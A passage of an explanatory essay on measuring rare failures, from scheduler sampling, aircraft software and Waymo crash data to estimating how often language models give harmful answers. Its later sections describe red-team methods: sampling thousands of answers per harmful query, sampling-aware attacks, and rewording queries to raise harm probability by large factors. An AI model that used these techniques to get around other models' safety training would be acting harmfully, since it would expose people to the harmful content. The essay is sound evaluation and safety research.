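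Nondeterminism makes the frequency check more permissive, because each run may have a different scheduler. Gerhold and Stoelinga average the probabilities over the schedulers of all the runs, and the system passes if any permitted combination of schedulers fits the data well enough. If the specification permits both coins from the earlier example, failure rates of 0.1% and 50% both pass. A pass means the observed behaviour is consistent with the specification. It doesn't show which schedulers the system will have when it is used, so the worst case has to come from the specification.

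The paper is a theoretical first step. Gerhold and Stoelinga had yet to build a working tool or prove that the method gives the right verdicts.

### Sampling schedulers

Engineers who can simulate a model of the system can set the scheduler themselves. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a virus in a computer network. (A Markov decision process is a model that combines nondeterministic and random choices.) If the virus spreads from each computer to the next at random, the model gives one probability that it reaches a particular target. If the virus can choose where to go next, that probability has a highest and a lowest value, and a purely random model could be far from both.

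Exact methods can calculate these two probabilities from a complete list of the system's states, but the list grows exponentially with the number of components and is too long for large systems. Statistical model checking runs simulations instead. D'Argenio and colleagues draw schedulers at random, simulate the system many times under each one, and keep the highest or lowest success rate.

A table of what a scheduler does after every possible history would also be too large to store, so their method represents each scheduler by a single number. At every nondeterministic choice, the program hashes this number together with the history so far, and the result seeds a random number generator that picks the action. A scheduler therefore always makes the same choice after the same history, while a separate generator handles the random choices. This lets the engineers run one scheduler thousands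 of times and estimate its success probability.

The number of runs needed for each scheduler grows slowly as more schedulers are tested. To estimate one scheduler's success probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, their formula requires 26,492 runs. For 300 schedulers, it requires about 55,000 runs each, or 16.5 million in total, for all 300 estimates to be this accurate with 99% confidence. Many of those runs are spent on schedulers that are clearly not the best. "Smart sampling" can reduce the work by a factor of more than 1,500 at this level of accuracy. It first uses a small share of the runs to estimate how common good schedulers are and how often they succeed, then draws a new set of candidates. After each round, it drops the worse half and gives their runs to the rest.

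The confidence level applies only to the schedulers in the sample, as D'Argenio and colleagues state. They add that a scheduler with a given property may exist even if a search finds none. The number of draws needed to find a nearly optimal scheduler depends on what share of all schedulers are nearly optimal. If half of them are, it takes two draws on average. But if a failure occurs only when an attacker picks the right one of two options at each of 20 steps, only about one scheduler in a million produces it, and finding one with 99% confidence would take about 4.8 million draws.

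Sampling schedulers has the same problem as relying on the largest value seen in a sample of runs. Even with perfect estimates for each scheduler, a random sample of 299 would show only, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of all schedulers do worse than the worst in the sample. This gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose at random and needs only one scheduler that works.

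Some schedulers may not be in the pool. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the method, lists sampling from only a subset of the possible schedulers as a limitation. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that there are usually far more schedulers than hash values, though they consider this a less serious limit than the number of schedulers they have time to test. Engineers can also miss the worst case by leaving out schedulers with memory. D'Argenio and colleagues give a small example where the best strategy is to take one action on the first visit to a state and another on the second, which a scheduler that looks only at the current state cannot do.

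### Server load as a hidden scheduler

A language model at temperature zero always picks the most probable token, yet the same query often produces different responses. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to other people's queries.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' queries in batches, and its software may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The resulting differences are usually tiny. But when two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the response then continues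 from a different token.

Nothing here is random for the server as a whole, since the same queries in the same batches give the same responses. But an individual user cannot control how busy the server is and usually cannot find out, so from the user's side the server load acts as a scheduler.

Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with responses of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When Thinking Machines switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

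The 8 in 1,000 depends on the batch sizes that happened to occur during the experiment, so it does not estimate a fixed probability. A tester with a private server and a constant batch size might see the same response 1,000 times while users of a busy server receive different ones. The difference was harmless here, since Queens is part of New York City. Thinking Machines did not test harmful queries, so the experiment does not show how much batching can change a failure rate.

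Unlike most schedulers, this one can be removed with only a moderate slowdown. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 responses took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved consistent version. But if a developer tests with the consistent version and deploys with the standard one, the variation remains in the deployed system.

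## One failure in a billion hours: aircraft software and driverless cars

Aviation sets the best-known reliability target of this kind. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the target for a civil airliner as fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, or one per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

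The target officially excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini object that if it comes from an analysis of acceptable risk, it has to cover every cause of failure. Critical flight software would then need to fail less than about once in a billion hours, and someone would have to show that it does.

### Why testing takes too long

Software fails when an input reaches a fault already in the program, not because it wears out. Since inputs arrive unpredictably, so do failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, therefore give every input the same small probability of causing a failure. They add that a probability that changed during the flight would need even more testing.

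A system that just meets the target would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before failing. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 34 years, but Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

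Faster testing helps only if the system receives few inputs in use. Flight controls process ten or more per second, so testing them faster saves little time. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct.

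Testers could also fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli try this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would reduce the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

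The improvement slows because testing first finds the faults that cause frequent failures. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 between its 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long period of operation would rule that out.

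### Three versions of one program

Engineers protect aircraft against broken hardware by installing spares, and they can try the same with software. Separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input.

Suppose each version fails on one execution in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three executions in a trillion, or about once in 100 million hours at one execution per second. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate with 95% confidence would take five weeks of testing for each version, whereas confirming the combined system's rate directly would take about 32,000 years.

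This saving comes entirely from assuming independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that without that assumption, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams writing them never influence each other.

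For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail together on one in 10,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail together on only one in a million. The second version still makes the system ten times as reliable, but with independent failures it would have made it 1,000 times as reliable.

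Testers cannot confirm that software versions fail independently at the level they need. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. Anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### What prior evidence can add

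Engineers also know how a program was designed, what they have proved about it and how similar programs have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates that prior with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like failures and hours already observed. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of at least t more is

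((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

For a tester who considers all failure rates equally plausible, a is 1 and b is 0, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing then has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. The tester must therefore observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

A tester who starts out more confident needs a shorter test, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini ask what prior would give a system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. One such prior, with a = 0.11 and b = 837, already gives the system a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

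In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on a different kind of prior, the probability that a program has no faults at all, which they call its "probability of perfection". Good design and proof are mainly evidence of such perfection. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this evidence without requiring a full prior. Engineers state only the belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the program has no dangerous fault, and assume the worst about everything else.

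Let θ be that confidence, and suppose that a faulty program would fail at rate λ per hour. After t₀ failure-free hours, the probability of failure in the next hour is approximately

λ(1 − θ)e^(−λt₀) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt₀)).

The conservative answer uses the λ that makes this largest. A program with a very high rate would probably have failed during the test, and one with a very low rate adds little risk, so the worst value lies in between, at roughly one failure per t₀ hours. The table shows how much failure-free operation is needed to bring the risk in the next hour down to one in a billion:

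| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Failure-free hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million | 32,000 |
| 90% | 39 million | 4,500 |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 420 |
| 99.99% | 37,000 | 4 |

So a modest test can be enough, but only for someone who is almost certain beforehand, and past projects can rarely justify that much certainty. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes support 90% confidence, but 99.99% would take 9,998, and confirming each one would take a long operating record. A proof might justify more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real aircraft. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data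 on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

Confidence that a program has no faults is more useful for a whole fleet, because a program without faults will not fail however long it flies. If 90% confidence is justified, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of no failures in its lifetime, about the same chance as a failure rate of one in a billion hours would give. But in the remaining 10% of cases, the outcome could be much worse, because a faulty program might fail many times.

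The certification guidelines for airliner software specify good development practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because the people who wrote them found no method that could confirm such a rate. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety systems.

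### 275 million miles

Driverless cars have an easier target, because human drivers have fatal accidents far more often than once in a billion hours. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than this. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

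Robotaxi fleets now cover such distances. Waymo, the largest US operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, those rates amount to about 180 crashes for Waymo and 1,020 for human drivers.

The human figure is an estimate, partly because Waymo has to correct for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. However, researchers funded by car insurers found a similar reduction. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes their study of 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, which found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. In Austin, though, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

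The precision of a measured rate depends on the number of events, not directly on the number of miles. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 events. Waymo's cars have had nearly twice that many injury crashes. At the human death rate, driverless cars would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. If they were five times as safe, they would have to travel 44 billion.

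At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after being struck by another car. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and Waymo's mileage analysis does not. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate result on fatal crashes.

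Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, or about three crashes instead of 58. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Bayesian methods can use these simulations as prior evidence, but the simulations cover only situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes, and a driverless car may make mistakes that human drivers rarely make.

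### When past miles stop being representative

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's comment that the RAND argument assumes the system and how people use it stay the same. Waymo changes both by regularly releasing new software and expanding into new areas, and its published crash rates combine all versions.

Combining data from different software versions can hide a recent change. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million of the 271 million miles between April and June 2026. If new software had doubled the injury crash rate in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Older miles may also make the current software look worse than it is, since the analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

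A cautious tester would start counting again after each release. This is practical for injury crashes. Waymo drives about four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo about three, so a release as bad as a human driver would soon stand out. For deaths, the test would need 275 million miles, which would take well over a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then. In both cases, Waymo would get the evidence only after the release was carrying passengers.

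Waymo's expansion to freeways shows what can happen when the operating area changes. It began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, and its results from 271 million miles on surface streets are weak evidence of how its cars behave on freeways. In April and May 2026, several cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July.

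On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The department said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to earlier ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

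The construction-zone incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected the injury crash rate even if it had included freeways. They were also unlikely to be independent, because cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, just as several versions of a program can fail on the same hard input. A large fleet accumulates miles quickly, but more miles on ordinary streets would not show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the department wants evidence of that before it lifts the ban.

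## Harmful answers that appear only after thousands of samples

Testers can measure fairly small failure rates directly, because sampling a language model's answer to the same query thousands of times takes only some computing. Many evaluations instead use one answer to each query, usually the greedy answer, which the model produces by picking the most probable token at every step. If that answer is a refusal, the query counts as safe, even if one sampled answer in a thousand would be harmful.

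*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed judging a model's whole output distribution instead of only its greedy answers. The researchers tested a model that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that it had forgotten them, but its sampled answers still contained facts from the books. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%. The researchers also sampled 1,024 answers per query from three older models on a set of 100 harmful requests. The models mostly looked safe under greedy decoding, but sampling showed that none of them was reliably safe.

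For yes-or-no outcomes, they use the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, which reduces to the rule of three when no failures are observed. If none of 1,024 answers fails, the elicitation probability is at most 0.29%, with 95% confidence. For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, they use a more general bound. At this sample size, it adds 3.8 percentage points to the observed share of answers, so it is too coarse for rare failures.

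### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues took about ten times as many samples per query as Scholten and colleagues. They used the 313 harmful queries in StrongREJECT, which plainly ask for help with things like fraud. None contained a jailbreak, which is extra text or a disguise meant to get around a model's safety training. The researchers gave the queries to five open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model produced one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers per query at temperature 1.0, or about 3.1 million samples per model. A small language model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Scores of 0.75 and above counted as harmful.

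| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the number of queries with a harmful answer rose from 1 to 56. The other 257 queries produced none, so for each of them the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of eliciting a harmful answer.

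The right-hand column shows what a persistent user could obtain, not how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer half the time on 2% of queries and never on the rest, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving one each time it answers any query. With one sample per query, the first model gives a harmful answer on about 1% of queries and the second on about 0.1%. With 10,000 samples per query, the first gives at least one harmful answer on 2% of queries and the second on nearly all of them. The second model is therefore a tenth as likely to give a harmful answer to someone who asks once, but much more likely to give one to someone who keeps asking.

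The safety ranking of real models can also reverse as the number of samples grows. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more queries after 1,000 samples per query. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for models under attack. Against one automated attack, the small model Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of queries with a single sample, compared with 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With 50 samples, Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%. Published attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the testers took the same number of samples.

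Beyer and colleagues also sampled answers without any attack, using 100 harmful queries from a different collection, HarmBench. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 12% of the queries on one sample, 31% within ten, 56% within 100 and 71% within 1,000. These percentages are higher than in Angell and colleagues' experiment, but the queries were different and the threshold for harm was lower. In both experiments, the number of queries that drew a harmful answer kept rising with more samples.

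Some of this growth could come from switching from greedy to sampled answers rather than from taking more samples. Scholten and colleagues found that sampled answers were more toxic on average than greedy ones. But Beyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference across all their experiments, with harmful behaviour in 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers. If single samples are no worse than greedy answers, repeated sampling must explain nearly all of the increase.

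### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge that is accurate enough for 313 answers may not be accurate enough for three million. Suppose a model never produces a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. With 10,000 samples per query, each query has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so the model appears to fail on about 198 of the 313 queries.

The judge cannot have had that error rate on every model, because Olmo-3-7B had hits on only 18% of queries. But a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 would be enough to produce all of Olmo's hits. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 150,000 harmless answers and find that the judge had flagged none of them. A low rate for Olmo would not show that the rate is also low for the Llama models, because a judge is more likely to be wrong about a rambling half-answer than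 about a flat refusal, and models differ in how often they produce each.

The way the share of flagged queries grows with more samples is some evidence that the hits are not all false alarms. Beyer and colleagues' test without attacks flagged 31% of queries within ten samples and 56% within 100. If every query had the same false-alarm rate, a rate high enough to flag 31% within ten samples would flag 98% within 100. The probability of a hit must therefore vary a great deal between queries. One would expect this if the hits were real, although false alarms could also be more common on some queries than on others.

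Human checks of the StrongREJECT judge are less reassuring. Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 answers that it had flagged as harmful. The graders judged 59% of the flagged greedy answers to be harmful, and 54% of those that were the only flagged answer in a batch of samples. Correcting for these false positives lowers the estimated success rate of the attack described above against Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 62% of queries at 50 samples, and from 32% to 25% at one sample. The correction is smaller at 50 samples because most successful batches contained several flagged answers, at least one of which was probably harmful.

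*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined more than 6,000 answers that the same judge had flagged, and human labellers considered many of them harmless. It recommends collecting several flagged answers per query instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged answer has a 54% chance of being actually harmful and the judge's errors are independent, two flagged answers give 79% confidence that the model really failed, and four give 96%. Independence is doubtful, though, because wording that misleads the judge once can do so again. Adding judges may not help much either, since on some queries the study's four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

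These figures do not apply directly to Angell and colleagues' results. Their threshold was stricter, which should remove some false alarms. But their rarest hits occurred once in 10,000 answers, and false alarms make up a larger share of hits as real failures become rarer. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000, about ten out of eleven hits are false.

Angell and colleagues report no human review of the flagged answers. They print one, from Llama-3.1-8B, to a request for help making a fake ID. It warns that this is illegal in many places, then begins to list general steps. It scored 0.75, the lowest score that counts as harmful, and readers could reasonably disagree about how much it helps. Reading one flagged answer for each of Olmo's 56 queries would take little time and show how much of the increase is real.

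So the exact percentages are uncertain, particularly for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, where few queries had hits. The general finding is more secure, because even if only 54% of Llama-3.1-8B's queries with hits involved real harm, the model would still have failed on 40% of all queries, compared with 1.6% on greedy answers.

### Reweighting answers from an altered model

Direct sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare. If a single query's elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, estimating it to within about 20% with 95% confidence takes roughly a million answers. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing answers from a different distribution, in which harmful answers are common, and then correcting for the difference.

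Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers x harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is the total probability of all harmful answers:

p = Σ P(x) h(x).

Now take an altered model that gives answer x with probability Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

This is the average value of [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) when x comes from the altered model. A tester can therefore estimate p by drawing k answers from the altered model, adding up P(x)/Q(x) for the harmful ones, and dividing the sum by k. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is exactly p.

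For example, suppose a query has only one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives half the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the true value. Sampling the original model directly would take five million answers to reach the same precision, and 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

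Real cases are harder because there are many harmful answers and their weights differ. An answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens, so small differences build up. If the original model gives each token in a 100-token answer 90% of the probability that the altered model does, the weight is about 1 in 38,000. At 80% per token, it is about 1 in five billion. When weights vary this much, a few answers can dominate the average, and the estimate changes a lot between batches of samples.

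The ideal altered model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every answer would then have the weight p, and a single sample would give the exact result. Nobody can build this model, because that would require already knowing which answers are harmful and their total probability.

Angell and colleagues approximate it with a copy of the original model, adjusting the copy's internal activity as it runs so that it refuses less often. A stronger adjustment makes harmful answers more common but also makes the answers less like the original's, which spreads out the weights. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with those of the original model, and can switch to the original alone after a certain number of tokens, which makes the ratio for every later token exactly 1. They choose the adjustment strength, the blend and the switching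 point using a tenth of the queries, then use the same altered copy for every query.

With 1,000 samples per query from this copy, the StrongREJECT estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The researchers also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) on 20 ordinary questions for each trait, and 500 samples were enough for these. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size in these tests, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

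The factor covers only the number of samples. It leaves out the computing needed to calculate each answer's probability under both models and to search for good settings. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own models, but an outside tester who can only query a closed model cannot.

### Harm that the altered copy misses

Importance sampling has a coverage condition, which requires that the altered copy be able to give every harmful answer the original model could give. If Q(x) is zero for some harmful answer, the sum leaves that answer out regardless of the number of samples.

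Language models that sample from the full softmax distribution easily meet this condition because every text has some positive probability, so meeting it guarantees very little. To be useful in practice, the altered copy must give each important kind of harmful answer often enough to show up in a few hundred samples.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has only two possible harmful answers. The first complies from the first word and appears once in a million runs. The second begins with a refusal but then gives the information anyway, and appears once in 10,000 runs. The true elicitation probability is therefore 101 in a million. An altered copy of the model that rarely refuses might produce the first answer in half its runs and the second only once in ten million.

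In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 take the direct route, each with a weight of 0.000002. The estimate is one in a million, about 100 times too low. It still looks precise, because its apparent standard error is about 4.5% of its value and a second batch of 500 would almost certainly give a similar estimate.

The method is still unbiased. About once in 20,000 batches, the copy does begin with a refusal and then gives the information. That answer has a weight of 1,000, so it raises the batch's estimate to about 2, which is impossible for a probability. Averaged over all batches, these rare overestimates exactly offset the thousands of estimates that are too low, but this doesn't help a tester who has only one batch.

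Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples the method needs. Let P_H be the original model's distribution restricted to harmful answers, so that P_H(x) = P(x)/p for each of them. Then take

D = the average of ln[P_H(x)/Q(x)] over answers drawn from P_H.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The number of samples required is roughly e^D when the logarithm does not vary too much around its average. For direct sampling, where Q is the original model, the formula gives 1/p. In the example with two routes, it gives about eight million samples for the altered copy, while direct sampling would need on the order of 10,000.

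So a poor altered copy can be far worse than none. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove more generally that if the altered distribution makes the event much rarer than it originally was, direct sampling gives a reliable estimate at some sample sizes where importance sampling does not. They also give an exact condition for importance sampling to work as the event becomes rarer: the altered copy's probability of giving a typical harmful answer must be much larger than that answer's share of the original model's harm divided by the number of samples. In the example, the second route makes up 99% of the harm, so with 500 samples the copy would have to take it much more often than once in 500 runs, but it takes it only once in ten million.

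Testers cannot check this condition from the samples, because it depends on harmful answers that may not be among them. A common practice is to stop sampling when the estimated variance is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is unsafe, because the variance can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong. They propose checking instead whether a single weight dominates the total, but then give an example where this check also fails. In the example, the tester samples evenly from a million points, while the true distribution puts about half its probability on one of them. A thousand samples will almost always miss that point. Every other point has a weight of 0.5, so the samples show no variation and the estimate of the total probability is 0.5 instead of 1.

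The blending in Angell and colleagues' method gives limited protection. If the blend gives the original model's probabilities a half share at each token, the altered copy's probability for a 100-token answer can still be as low as the original's divided by 2^100. Drawing a tenth of all complete answers from the unaltered model would be safer, because no weight could then exceed 10. Even then, the tester would need about 30,000 answers from the unaltered model to have a 95% chance of seeing a route that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

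Comparing the altered copy with direct sampling can reveal routes to harm that the copy misses, but only if direct sampling finds them. Angell and colleagues made this comparison only for queries where 10,000 direct samples had produced some harm, which excluded 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B and 73% for Phi-4. Their results are therefore good evidence that the altered copy covers the main routes to harm when the elicitation probability is well above 1 in 10,000, but weak evidence for smaller probabilities, where a faster method would be most useful.

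The comparison is also hard to interpret near the limit. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that direct sampling finds nothing and the query drops out of the comparison. If the query stays in, the direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high. A correct importance-sampling estimate would then look at least ten times too low, as would an estimate that was wrong because the altered copy had missed most of the harm. Angell and colleagues warn that their direct estimates are unreliable for the rarest behaviour. The comparison also cannot detect errors by the judge, because both methods use the same one.

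### The same query in other words

Because estimating the risk for each query took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test many more queries. They used another language model, Grok-3, to reword each StrongREJECT query in 25 ways. Grok-3 refused to reword four queries related to biological hazards, which left 309 queries and 7,725 rewordings. The researchers did not ask for jailbreaks, and the rewordings read like different people asking for the same thing.

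Rewording a query could greatly change its estimated elicitation probability. For a query about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.0015, or 300 million times higher, with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings. For a query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28.

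The high estimates are more trustworthy than the low ones, because direct sampling can confirm them. For 100 of the queries, the researchers directly sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These were fresh samples, so the increase cannot come merely from picking rewordings whose estimates happened to be too high.

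Confirming an estimate of 5 in a trillion this way would take hundreds of billions of answers, so nobody can do it. The estimate could be far too low if a more common route to harm did not appear in the altered copy's answers. One of the estimates for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, which means only that the judge rated no answer in the batch as harmful. The ratio of 300 million is therefore uncertain, but the jump to 0.0015 or 0.28 would be large even if the original probability were 1 in 10,000.

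Some of the difference may come from changes in meaning. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent, but in one of their published examples, a request about beating up a neighbour became a request about physically confronting one. A model might reasonably treat the milder version as less dangerous. The comparison is also between one original and the worst of 25 alternatives, so it shows how widely the risk varies between wordings, not that rewording a query usually makes it more dangerous.

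A tester therefore learns little about a request by testing only one wording. Suppose a tester can collect 2,600 answers for a request with 26 possible wordings. One wording has an elicitation probability of 0.14, and each of the others has one in ten million. If all 2,600 answers come from one of the low-probability wordings, the chance of seeing any harm is about 0.03%. With 100 answers for each wording, it is almost 100%. With only one answer per wording, it falls to 14%, so the tester needs to try many wordings and sample each one repeatedly. If users choose among the wordings equally often, about one in 190 of their attempts will produce harm, even though 25 of the 26 wordings would pass almost any test.

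An attacker may also need fewer samples after finding a wording with a high elicitation probability, instead of asking the same thing 10,000 times. Beyer and colleagues found that attacks that combined a search over inputs with repeated sampling succeeded on up to 37 percentage points more queries for the same amount of computing. Most of the search methods they tested did little to improve the inputs, and much of the success came from taking more samples. Where the search helped, it mainly reduced refusals and did not make the remaining answers more harmful.

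Twenty-five rewordings still cover only a tiny part of what users might type. Angell and colleagues use their estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among queries they have not tested. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues instead vary the query and always take the greedy answer, which lets them test closed models without access to the weights. Their probabilities apply to artificial prompts generated from another model's vocabulary, and they caution against using the figures to estimate how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

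## Agents that must succeed on every attempt

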